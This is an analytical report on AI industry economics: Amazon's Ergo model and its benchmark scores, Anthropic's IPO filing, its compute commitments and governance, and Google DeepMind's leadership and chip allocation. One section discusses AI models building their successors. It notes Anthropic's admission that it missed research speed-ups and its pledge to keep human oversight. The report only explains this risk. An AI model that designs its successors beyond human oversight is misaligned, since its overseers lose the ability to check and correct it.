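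A separate AGI Lab in San Francisco closed not long after the change. Amazon had founded it in December 2024 with several dozen people from the startup Adept, and it grew to about 80, according to GeekWire. Its head, David Luan, left in February 2026, in the same week that Amazon announced its investment in OpenAI. He wrote that "with AGI so close", he wanted to spend all his time teaching AI systems new capabilities (Bonifield, 2026, *Amazon’s AGI lab leader is leaving*). Amazon later closed the San Francisco site and cut jobs elsewhere in its AGI organisation. It said Abbeel's research would continue.

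Amazon gave up its AGI lab and lost two senior leaders, but it was also moving people and money into one larger project. The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* was therefore half right to describe the closure as Amazon quitting "a race it never led".

### From Nova to Ergo

Until mid-2026, Amazon's main models were the Nova family. It launched the second generation in December 2025 and less than eight months later began winding down most of its flagship Nova models, including the high-end Premier and Omni, the video generator Reel and the image generator Canvas (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*). Existing customers could keep using them, but some staff said the products were in "keep the lights on" mode. Amazon moved the resources to Abbeel's group, Frontier Model Research.

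The group released its first model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026. Ergo is designed for writing software and for other office work that an agent can do in many steps. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active at a time, and costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens (Fried, 2026, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*). It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, adapt it and run it on their own machines. Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of AWS, told Fried that Ergo was the first product of a "production line" for models that Amazon had started building about 11 months earlier. That was soon after DeSantis took over.

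Amazon (2026) published Ergo's scores on twelve tests, including three of its own. The table shows the scores for six of the tests, alongside those of Kimi K3.1 Pro (a Chinese open-weight model) and two closed models from the developers Amazon funds. Amazon ran many of the tests itself and took other results from independent leaderboards.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
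|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's own, software) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 | 80.8 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 44.9 |
| DeepSWE (public, software) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 71.2 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (public, software) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 69.9 | 65.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (public) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 | 67.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA (public, office work) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.4 | 68.5 |

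Ergo has a good claim to be the best American open-weight model for software, since it beat the others on all seven coding tests. Against Kimi, it won all three of Amazon's own tests but only one of the nine public ones, so whether it is the better model depends on whose tests one trusts.

Amazon considers its own tests the most objective because it kept their data out of training. This is a fair point, since developers can train too closely to a public test. But Amazon drew the tasks from its own businesses, from retail to chip design, and an Amazon model may suit them for reasons that won't help a hospital or a bank. Public results are probably a better guide for customers whose work is very different from Amazon's.

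The gap between Ergo and the best closed models is clearer. On DeepSWE, Ergo scored higher than GPT-6 Astra and almost matched Claude Fable 5.2. But on Ultra Long Horizon, Fable scored more than three times as high as Ergo, even though Amazon advertises Ergo for long tasks.

Ergo's advantages are speed and, to a lesser extent, price. On AI SWE, it took an average of 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi. It produces more than 400 tokens a second on Trainium3. A "Turbo" version, which Amazon has so far offered only as a limited preview, reaches 2,200 by using Trainium3 to process the prompt and a new chip with a large amount of fast built-in memory to generate the answer. Wood argued that speed also improves quality, because an agent that writes, tests and corrects its work can go through more rounds in the same time.

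### Why Amazon builds models at all

Jassy has made the best case against Amazon building its own frontier model. According to Gerut, he said in July that Amazon could have "a wildly successful business" without one because no single model would dominate. The sales figures supported his argument. AWS revenue had grown 37% in a year, and customers had spent more on Bedrock in the second quarter than in all earlier quarters combined. Amazon had achieved this mainly by selling other companies' models and renting out computers.

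Amazon says Ergo fills a gap its partners have left. Wood told Fried that businesses want models they can adapt with their own data and run where they choose. Many of the leading models of this kind are Chinese, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models are closed, so Amazon sees an opening for a capable open model from a "trusted, U.S. based organization". But the gap is narrower than this suggests, because Nvidia, Meta and several startups also offer American open-weight models, and Amazon itself sells access to Chinese ones.

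Giving a model away also makes more sense for a cloud company than for most developers. Amazon can earn money by running Ergo for customers who would rather not buy their own chips, and it doesn't have to share that revenue with another developer because the model is its own.

Jassy's argument about designing chips and models together is probably Amazon's strongest reason to build its own models. Engineers who train a large model learn where a chip is slow, and they can change both. Amazon's partners may also benefit, because DeSantis said Amazon would adapt other companies' models to the fast two-chip system (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Ergo could pay for itself this way even if few customers used it. But Anthropic's engineers already advise Amazon on its chips, so the extra benefit of an in-house model is hard to judge.

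Ergo is tuned for Amazon's chips. It works with the standard software for running open models, but it is unclear how easily it will run on other hardware, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). If it runs much better on AWS than anywhere else, customers will have less of the independence that Amazon promises them.

Analysts were lukewarm about Ergo. Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester said that it "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone", according to Herrera (2026) in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*. He saw it as part of Amazon's habit of making in-house versions of things it sells for others. Herrera added that Amazon's AI strategy had lacked focus over the years. The short life of the second Nova generation supports that criticism and gives customers a reason to hesitate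 before building on another Amazon model. Ergo's open weights partly reduce that risk, because a company that has downloaded the model can keep using it even if Amazon stops developing it.

Selling Ergo also conflicts with Amazon's investments. If a customer switches from Claude to Ergo, Amazon may earn more from that customer, but Anthropic, in which Amazon owns a large stake, earns less. The same is true of OpenAI. For now the conflict is fairly small, because Ergo competes mostly with Kimi and other open models for work that doesn't need the best system. It would grow if DeSantis met his target, because Amazon would then be selling a cheap substitute for the products that Anthropic and OpenAI need to sell to pay their AWS bills.

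## Anthropic and the companies that supply its computing

Several companies that sell computing to Anthropic, including Amazon, also own part of it, resell its models or compete with it. Most of the terms of these deals became public on October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration document for selling shares to the public. Anthropic amended the document on November 2, 10 and 17.

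Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day. A day before setting the price, the company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, CBS News reported in *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). Anthropic received about $79.4 billion of that before fees, and existing shareholders who sold received the rest. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) put the company's valuation at its debut at $1.5 trillion.

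### What each supplier provides

| Company | Investment and stake at listing | Compute commitment | Chips | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion; 14.6% | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Trainium | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Google | About $33 billion; 13.4% | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | TPU | Only after a serious breach by Google |
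| Microsoft | $5 billion promised in 2025; stake not stated | At least $44.9 billion, to May 2033 | Nvidia | After a serious breach, or for capacity that never arrives |
| Nvidia | $10 billion promised in 2025; stake not stated | None reported | Its own, through other suppliers | – |
| SpaceX | None reported | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Nvidia | 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

The three cloud contracts are the hardest to leave. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that if Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. The minimum for Google was about $114.5 billion in the October filing and $6.8 billion higher a week later.

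Amazon's April 2026 promise to invest more in Anthropic depended on "certain commercial milestones", which the S-1 describes in more detail. Anthropic can still receive up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion, unlocking each step by meeting milestones for compute capacity under its contracts with Amazon. This ties Amazon's investment closely to its own sales. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When they fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by paying Anthropic less under some of their commercial agreements.

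Those loans should have converted into shares, but that would have taken Amazon's stake over its 12% limit. Google's limit is 14.99%. Zinner reported that each investor can waive its own limit, so the limits do little to protect Anthropic from a partner that wants a larger stake. They probably exist mainly for the investors' benefit, for example to avoid merger reviews. Amazon's 14.6% stake at the listing was above 12%, which suggests that it had waived its limit or that the figure counts loans it has yet to convert.

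Nolan (2026) reported that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in June and had promised in April to invest up to $40 billion more, with $10 billion immediately and the rest if Anthropic met milestones. The S-1 describes a smaller package, in which Google had bought $10 billion of non-voting shares and Anthropic could ask for up to $20 billion more until December 2030. To get that money, Anthropic has to meet revenue targets, which it says it has exceeded in the past, and conditions under some of its compute contracts. It is unclear what happened to the other $10 billion Nolan reported.

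Anthropic had drawn none of the $20 billion by the end of June. But by the listing, Google and Amazon had together invested about $51 billion, of which $18 billion was Amazon's and about $33 billion was Google's. Google had therefore probably invested much more since June, either through this arrangement or by buying shares alongside the public offering. Such a purchase could also have reduced the $20 billion by up to half.

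SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns xAI, which develops the rival Grok models. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Futurum Group identified the sites as Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Anthropic expects to have all the capacity by December, when the bill will reach about $3.1 billion a month.

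Either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their two agreements on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Anthropic could leave one by early April and the other by the end of May. Even if it paid the full rate from the start of December, it would pay less than $19 billion of the $120.5 billion between then and leaving both agreements.

Anthropic has also started Anthropic Direct, a program to depend less on the big cloud companies. Outside partners secure the land and power and manage the data centre, and Anthropic leases the computing inside it. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic secures the buildings early but delays its commitments to particular chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". Anthropic should therefore be less likely to end up with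 the wrong chips, though it will still owe rent on the data centres it has leased.

### Why the totals range from $145 billion to $900 billion

By mid-2026, the publicly known commitments totaled about $145 billion, according to the investment firm inter.capital. It counted three agreements, but those with Amazon ($100 billion) and SpaceX ($45 billion) account for the whole sum. The third, with Google and Broadcom, apparently added nothing because the companies had announced its size in gigawatts, not dollars.

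The October S-1 revealed far more, but it left the totals in its table of contractual commitments blank, so readers had to add up the contracts themselves. Forlini counted $542 billion to $567 billion. That included $417 billion in agreements starting in 2026 and 2027, and $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's TPU chips, which Google and other suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031. Mowshowitz counted roughly $800 billion. The difference is close to the minimum of $269 billion that Anthropic then owed Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Forlini may have left those contracts out.

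Anthropic supplied its own total for compute commitments in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the total was $895.4 billion in the first amendment and $900.9 billion in the second, which included obligations running to 2045. The roughly $800 billion figure is out of date.

| When in 2026 | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
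| Mid-year | About $145 billion | Announced sums for Amazon and SpaceX |
| October 26 | $542–567 billion | Forlini's count of the S-1 |
| October 28 | Roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz's count of the S-1 |
| November 2 | $895.4 billion | Anthropic's total for commitments of every kind |
| November 10 | $900.9 billion | The same total, updated |

Most of the increase since mid-year comes from contracts that the earlier figure left out or that have since grown. The SpaceX deal has nearly tripled from $45 billion. Google's minimum and the Anthropic Direct leases add almost $250 billion, and the later TPU deliveries add at least $125 billion more. The S-1 also covers smaller suppliers that got less attention, such as the cloud companies Lambda and Nscale.

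Anthropic may never have to pay the full November 2 total. About $213.8 billion of it is for agreements that one side can already end, or that will start only if a supplier obtains financing, buildings or permits. For example, Anthropic will not owe $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment if Lambda does not secure a lease on its facility. Without these agreements, the total is about $682 billion.

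The $682 billion probably still overstates the commitments Anthropic cannot easily escape. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of the conditional amount by September 2027, but the SpaceX agreements would cost about $31 billion between December and September 2027 if both companies kept them. Most of the SpaceX spending must therefore fall outside the conditional category. If Anthropic's total includes the full $120.5 billion, leaving SpaceX in the spring would save it roughly another $100 billion, and about $580 billion would remain hard to escape.

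Whether Anthropic can pay depends more on its near-term bills. It owes $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's revenue over that year would be $81.7 billion if growth slowed sharply, or $193.6 billion if it continued at the third quarter's pace. The commitments would take 87% of revenue in the first case and 37% in the second. The first case would almost certainly mean large losses, since Anthropic also has to pay staff and cover other costs.

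Anthropic could cover such losses for some time. Its public offering and the accompanying sale of shares to its suppliers added about $105 billion to the cash it held in June, bringing the total to $237 billion before fees and any cash used or earned since June. That is slightly more than half of the $451.6 billion that Anthropic expects its commitments to cost by the end of 2030.

Anthropic ran short of long-term computing capacity in the third quarter and bought short-term compute, which costs considerably more. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, after a profit in the second quarter. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, up from 48 cents. It blamed the loss on $5.0 billion of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching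 donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion. The higher price of short-term compute shows why Anthropic signs such long contracts despite the risk.

### Who controls Anthropic

Amazon and Google own more than a quarter of Anthropic but cannot vote their shares. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic has five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public.

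| Class | Holder | Voting power | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
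| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' single Class F share always carries 50.1% of the vote. If they vote together, they therefore win any ordinary shareholder vote, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose, however many shares the public buys. If Amazon or Google sells shares to an unaffiliated buyer, those shares will generally turn into Class A stock and gain a vote, but this will not weaken the founders.

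The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people with no financial interest in Anthropic who choose most of its directors. Anthropic, like OpenAI's for-profit arm, is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors the freedom to consider more than profit. In its explanation of the trust, Anthropic wrote that this freedom was not enough to deal with the problems it expected very powerful AI to cause. Shareholders normally elect directors, so directors who put safety ahead of profit might soon lose their seats. The directors chosen by the trust don't depend on shareholders' votes. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who had advised Anthropic on the arrangement as outside lawyers, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would gain its majority gradually.

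On paper, the trust has more power on the board, and the founders have more among shareholders. A board majority can normally dismiss a chief executive, so the trust's directors could remove Dario Amodei, and the founders' ordinary votes could not replace those directors. However, Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. Neither group can do so alone, and public investors and the cloud companies cannot do so at all.

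This override weakens the trust when Anthropic would need it most. If the trustees wanted to delay a profitable model because they thought it was dangerous, founders and employees whose shares might lose value from the delay could overrule them. OpenAI's employees helped bring back Altman in 2023 just by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and they also have a formal vote. The counterargument is that trustees can also make mistakes, and a company needs some way to correct a small group that nobody outside the group elects.

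The trust's majority may also be weaker in practice than on paper. Before the listing, the trust could fill four of the seven board seats. One of the four was vacant in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei, the chief executive, broke ties. He could therefore win a vote with the support of the other two shareholder-chosen directors, even if all of the trust's directors opposed him.

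The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, and the agreement that governs the trust is not public. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who became a trustee in January 2026, fits that view. He is a former justice of the Supreme Court of California and led a foreign policy institute (Anthropic, 2026), experience that would be more useful for judging whether the company's managers behave responsibly than whether a new model is safe. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left.

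### Models that build their successors

Anthropic wants its models to do more and more of the work of making the next models. It calls the final stage, full recursive self-improvement, "closing the loop". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the steps so far. Employees at first wrote all the code themselves, then copied short pieces from chatbots. Coding agents later began to edit whole files, and agents can now run code and hand hours of work to other agents. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Code is only part of research, though, so this doesn't mean that the models improve eight times as fast.

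Mowshowitz calls this loop the core of Anthropic's business plan and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The reasoning starts from Anthropic's statement in its S-1, quoted in *Anthropic files S-1 paperwork for blockbuster AI IPO* (Dotson, 2026), that its success depended largely on continuing to develop the "most advanced and capable AI models". A competitor whose models sped up its research would release a better model sooner. That model would speed up the next round of research even more, so the competitor's lead could keep growing. Anthropic's customers could switch to the better model at short notice, but Anthropic would still owe its suppliers the same minimum payments.

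Recent results support part of this argument, since customers do seem to react quickly when a developer falls behind. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but only 47% in the third, when Mowshowitz thinks its models had become less attractive relative to OpenAI's. But he also thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter. If so, a developer can fall behind for a few months and recover without having closed the loop. The claim that a lead would become permanent is a forecast about research that is much more automated than any company's is today.

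The strategy also increases Anthropic's dependence on its suppliers. A company that relies on human researchers can speed up by hiring, but one that relies on agents needs chips both to run the agents and to train the models they design. The same chips could serve paying customers, so late deliveries would slow both Anthropic's research and its sales.

On November 2, Anthropic added a warning to its S-1 that its research could speed up faster than its ability to make models safe. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (IT之家, 2026) relays the new passages, in which Anthropic disclosed that it had already failed to notice some large speed-ups in time and might do so again. It also said it might soon reach a threshold for AI-driven acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its main safety commitments, although no existing model had crossed it.

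IT之家 noted that sceptics may see such warnings as advertising, since an S-1 is partly a sales document and the prospect of self-improving AI could excite investors. A company can also protect itself from lawsuits by listing every risk it can think of. But Anthropic's admission that it missed speed-ups is more credible than the forecast, because it is unflattering and concerns something that has already happened.

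Anthropic added that it does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, and that it was considering changing its policy to keep people in control. This is in tension with its business argument, because if having AI design its successors decides who wins, a rival that removed people from the process could overtake Anthropic. That risk gives Anthropic a reason to want any slowdown to apply to the whole industry, as Mowshowitz says it does.

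### Anthropic's effect on Amazon's and Google's profits

Amazon has had other gains from its Anthropic investment besides the $16.8 billion before tax in the first quarter of 2026. According to Rijo, Amazon booked more income from that investment than from advertising, one of its largest businesses, in one quarter of the first half. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a Fortune report that roughly half of Amazon's and Google's recent AI profit gains came from increases in the recorded value of their Anthropic shares.

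These gains are real in that both companies could sell their Anthropic shares for far more than they paid, but the gains bring in no cash until the shares are sold. An investor who wants to know whether Amazon's AI business makes money should leave them out.

Anthropic itself recorded a loss as its valuation rose, because its convertible notes became more expensive to honour. This was the main reason for its net loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, a figure from a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). Its operating loss over the same period was only about $1.3 billion.

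Amazon's and Google's profits will probably swing more often now that Anthropic's shares trade every day. Nolan calculated that Google's stake was worth about $135 billion in June. A 10% fall from that level would erase $13.5 billion, even if Google's own businesses had an excellent quarter.

### How independent Anthropic is

Anthropic can reasonably claim to be independent of any single supplier. The minimums it owes Google and Amazon are each less than 14% of its total commitments, and the minimum it owes Microsoft is about 5%. It runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD, using software that assigns each job to suitable hardware. Anthropic says this software took years of investment. A developer that could use only one kind of chip would find it much harder to refuse a price increase.

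The two suppliers with the largest shareholdings in Anthropic also have reasons to treat it well. They cannot vote to change its plans, and harming Anthropic would reduce the value of their shares in it and probably their own reported profits.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are each a supplier, shareholder, reseller, customer and competitor of Anthropic. According to Forlini, Anthropic warned in the S-1 that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its business that "could inform their competitive strategies". Having three such suppliers protects Anthropic only partly, because in a severe chip shortage all three would want more capacity for their own models at the same time.

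Anthropic's software could move work from TPUs to Trainium in response to a price increase, but under its contract Anthropic would still owe Google the minimum. Using several suppliers protects Anthropic well if one of them fails to deliver, but not if it has ordered too much from all of them. Google's position is also stronger than its 14% suggests, because Anthropic expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on TPUs from 2028, and Google will have designed those chips even when other companies supply them.

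The most immediate risk comes from SpaceX. Its capacity will cost Anthropic about $9.3 billion a quarter once it is all in place, nearly as much as the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on all its computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. SpaceX, which owns a rival developer, could then withdraw a very large part of Anthropic's computing on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that this could happen before the replacement capacity arrives, because Anthropic expects nearly all of its conditional spending to come after September 2027. Some of the replacement projects depend on suppliers that still need to borrow the money to build them.

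SpaceX would lose a lot of revenue by doing this, however. An unnamed customer provided $5.0 billion, or 34.5%, of its third-quarter revenue, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. At the full rate, Anthropic could provide about half of SpaceX's revenue if SpaceX's other sales stayed level. Musk would have to want the chips for xAI badly enough to give up that revenue, or find another customer able to pay as much. Anthropic may well be the one to leave, since it has said it will replace expensive short-term computing as cheaper long-term capacity becomes available.

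## Google as owner of one lab and investor in another

Google owns the frontier developer Google DeepMind outright. DeepMind trains the Gemini models on Google's chips and in Google's data centres, largely with Google's advertising revenue. Google already owns whatever DeepMind builds, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI spent seven years negotiating over who would have rights to AGI. Google also owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power.

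### How DeepMind became part of Google

DeepMind aimed to build AGI from the start. Demis Hassabis gave a conference talk titled "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI" in 2010, the year he co-founded the company in London, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine history of the two companies. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $600 million, Analytics India Magazine reported.

The founders sold DeepMind on the condition that Google keep its technology out of military use and set up an ethics board to oversee the work. Google never publicly named the board's members. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, says Google agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything the government wants, including autonomous weapons. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, tried to prevent the agreement and resigned. The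 post treats the agreement as a broken promise. It may be one, but Google has not published the wording of the 2014 military condition, so outsiders can't tell whether it was legally binding or covered models that Google developed later.

DeepMind's founders also wanted more independence and asked for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought a single corporation should not control such powerful AI. They failed to get it after about two years of talks, and the attempt became public in 2021. They had little to bargain with, because DeepMind had no income at first and its later revenue came from work such as the WaveNet speech generator and features for Google's Android phones.

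In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. Hassabis ran the combined lab. The merger gave him many more researchers and much more computing power, but it also made the lab responsible for building Gemini, Google's most urgent product.

Hassabis gave up daily management of DeepMind in August 2026 and became its chairman, as well as chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Nobody took over his title of DeepMind CEO. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, now runs the laboratory as a senior vice president and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

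Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that the change meant Google was partly absorbing the lab (*How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026). One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson disputed this in Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026), saying that DeepMind kept its research autonomy and that London remained central. Both accounts could be accurate, because researchers can keep a good deal of freedom in their daily work while losing the executive who used to defend it.

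### What Hassabis and Pichai say about AGI

Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. For years he thought it was at least five to ten years away. In June 2026 he said three to five years, give or take a year, and in October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three years, according to The Paper's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026). *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It's soon."

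In February he also proposed an unusually hard test, the "Einstein test" (程, 2026, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*). Researchers would give an AI system only scientific knowledge from before 1901. To pass, the system would have to work out on its own what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect.

Almost every human scientist would fail this test, so Hassabis's forecast is bolder than the same forecast from a company that only expects AI to match ordinary professionals. His lab's *Levels of AGI* scale puts "competent AGI" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, so Google could reach AGI by one of its standards long before the other.

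The Einstein test would also be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1901 than modern models are trained on, so a system might fail for lack of training data. It might also pass by reproducing the answer from later material that slipped into that data.

On December 3, 2026, Hassabis told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AGI might be only a few years away, but that current models lack consistency and originality. Systems that do very advanced work still make mistakes on basic questions. Huxiu's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯* (2026) reports that his example of originality was coming up with a conjecture as important as the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. Proving such a conjecture would not be enough. He expects progress to come first in mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer, because the physical sciences still depend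 on experiments.

Pichai talks about AGI more as a reason for spending decisions. In July he said Google's first priority for its TPU chips was "to compete at the frontier in terms of AGI development" (Haranas, 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*). He did not define AGI. In April he had described much the same priority, the computing DeepMind needed to develop frontier models, without using the term. Google's policy seems to have changed less than his description of it.

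The weaknesses Pichai mentions are also more practical. In May he said Google was "a bit behind" in agentic coding and in tasks that take a long time. In July he said the next generation would need much larger base models, starting with Gemini 4, which Google was then training. By December, Google had built Gemini 4 into Search, Maps and Gmail. Money and chips may solve these problems, but nobody knows how much computing it would take to produce the originality Hassabis wants.

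### How Google divides its chips

Google doesn't have enough TPUs for everyone who wants them. Pichai told investors in April that Google Cloud's revenue "would have been higher" if the company could have met demand, according to the transcript of Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). The table shows how Google treats each group of users, based on what Pichai said between April and October.

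| Who wants the chips | How Google treats them |
|---|---|
| DeepMind, for research and training | First claim on capacity |
| Search, YouTube and other Google products | Long-range plans, made after DeepMind's needs |
| Google Cloud's own AI services, such as Gemini Enterprise | Most of the TPU capacity that goes to Cloud |
| Customers who want TPUs to run their own models | Cloud capacity under contract and, increasingly, TPUs in other companies' data centres |
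| New customers seeking capacity for 2027 | "Incredibly difficult" to supply |

Anthropic belongs in the fourth group, but it has a much stronger position than most customers because Google has already promised it capacity. *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Pichai said in October that Google Cloud's plans take existing commitments into account. DeepMind's first claim therefore probably applies mainly to capacity that Google hasn't yet sold. Anthropic is also too large a customer for Google to give low priority easily. Its minimum commitment of $121.3 billion equals almost a quarter of the $514 billion in signed business that Google Cloud reported for the end of June, although the commitment grew after that date.

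Customers without such a contract can run short of computing capacity. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Google limited Meta's use of Gemini because demand exceeded Google's capacity, and that Meta told its staff to conserve tokens. Meta depended on a competitor's models even though it develops its own frontier models.

Pichai described the priority for DeepMind as "forgoing short-term revenues" but didn't estimate how much. Google Cloud made an operating profit of $8.8 billion on $24.75 billion of revenue in the second quarter. At that margin, every $1 billion of sales it turned away would have cost about $360 million in profit. Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian said in September that Google's AI servers pay for themselves in less than two years, and that TPUs do so in half the time that other companies' graphics processors take (Haranas (2026),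 in *Google Cloud CEO*). By his figures, a TPU server that DeepMind used for two years could have earned back its cost by serving customers instead.

The case for accepting this cost is that Google uses DeepMind's models in nearly everything it sells. A better Gemini improves Search, the Gemini app and Cloud's AI services, while renting a chip to an outside customer brings in only rental income. Pichai added that frontier research helps Google anticipate which capabilities to prepare for.

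In August, Artificial Analysis told Fortune that Google's best released model was behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and at least one Chinese lab. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and some of Axios' sources inside Google partly blamed low morale. Anthropic had built a better model while running partly on Google's TPUs, even though DeepMind had priority for them, so priority access to the chips was evidently not enough to keep Google ahead.

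Google has tried to ease the shortage by spending more. In July it raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending to $195–205 billion and said it would temporarily rent computing from other companies, according to Techzine's *Google prioritizes AGI over cloud customers*. A summary of the earnings call in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026) gives SpaceX, which also rents computing to Anthropic, as an example. Pichai accepted the higher cost because it let Google keep large customers and sign multi-year contracts.

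Google has also begun selling TPUs outright, though it keeps most of them for itself (Ghoshal, 2026, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*). By the third quarter, sales of complete TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth of Google Cloud, whose revenue had risen 103% in a year to $30.7 billion (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). A customer that installs TPUs in its own building needs no space or power from Google, but it still takes chips that Google could have used. Pichai argued in April that outside sales bring economies of scale, which help Google pay for the next generation of chips.

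### Apple's decision to buy a model

Apple chose to buy a frontier model for Siri, its voice assistant, rather than wait until it could build one. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple would base its next generation of models on Gemini and use Google's cloud technology. Apple said its AI features would continue to run on its own devices and private servers. The companies did not publish a price, but Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

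If that figure is right, Apple's annual payment is about 0.5% of what Google expects to spend on buildings and equipment in 2026. The comparison somewhat overstates Apple's savings, since Google's spending also supports Search, YouTube and its cloud customers. It still shows why a company might prefer to buy a model rather than build one. Apple gets a strong model for its phones without financing the research or guessing how much computing the next one will need.

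In return, Apple depends on a company that competes with it in phones, and Apple has no obvious way to influence what DeepMind works on. Apple doesn't need AGI to improve Siri, and the announcement did not mention AGI. Apple's main protection is that it controls the software and the customer relationship, so it could replace Gemini with another model when the agreement ends. That would be harder if Apple stopped developing strong models of its own in the meantime.

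### Ownership compared with a contract

Pichai has far more power over DeepMind than any partner has over OpenAI or Anthropic. He can change its leadership, computing budget and priorities without negotiating with another company. Google can't do this at Anthropic, where its shares carry no vote. Pichai answers to Alphabet's board, and founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the shareholder votes.

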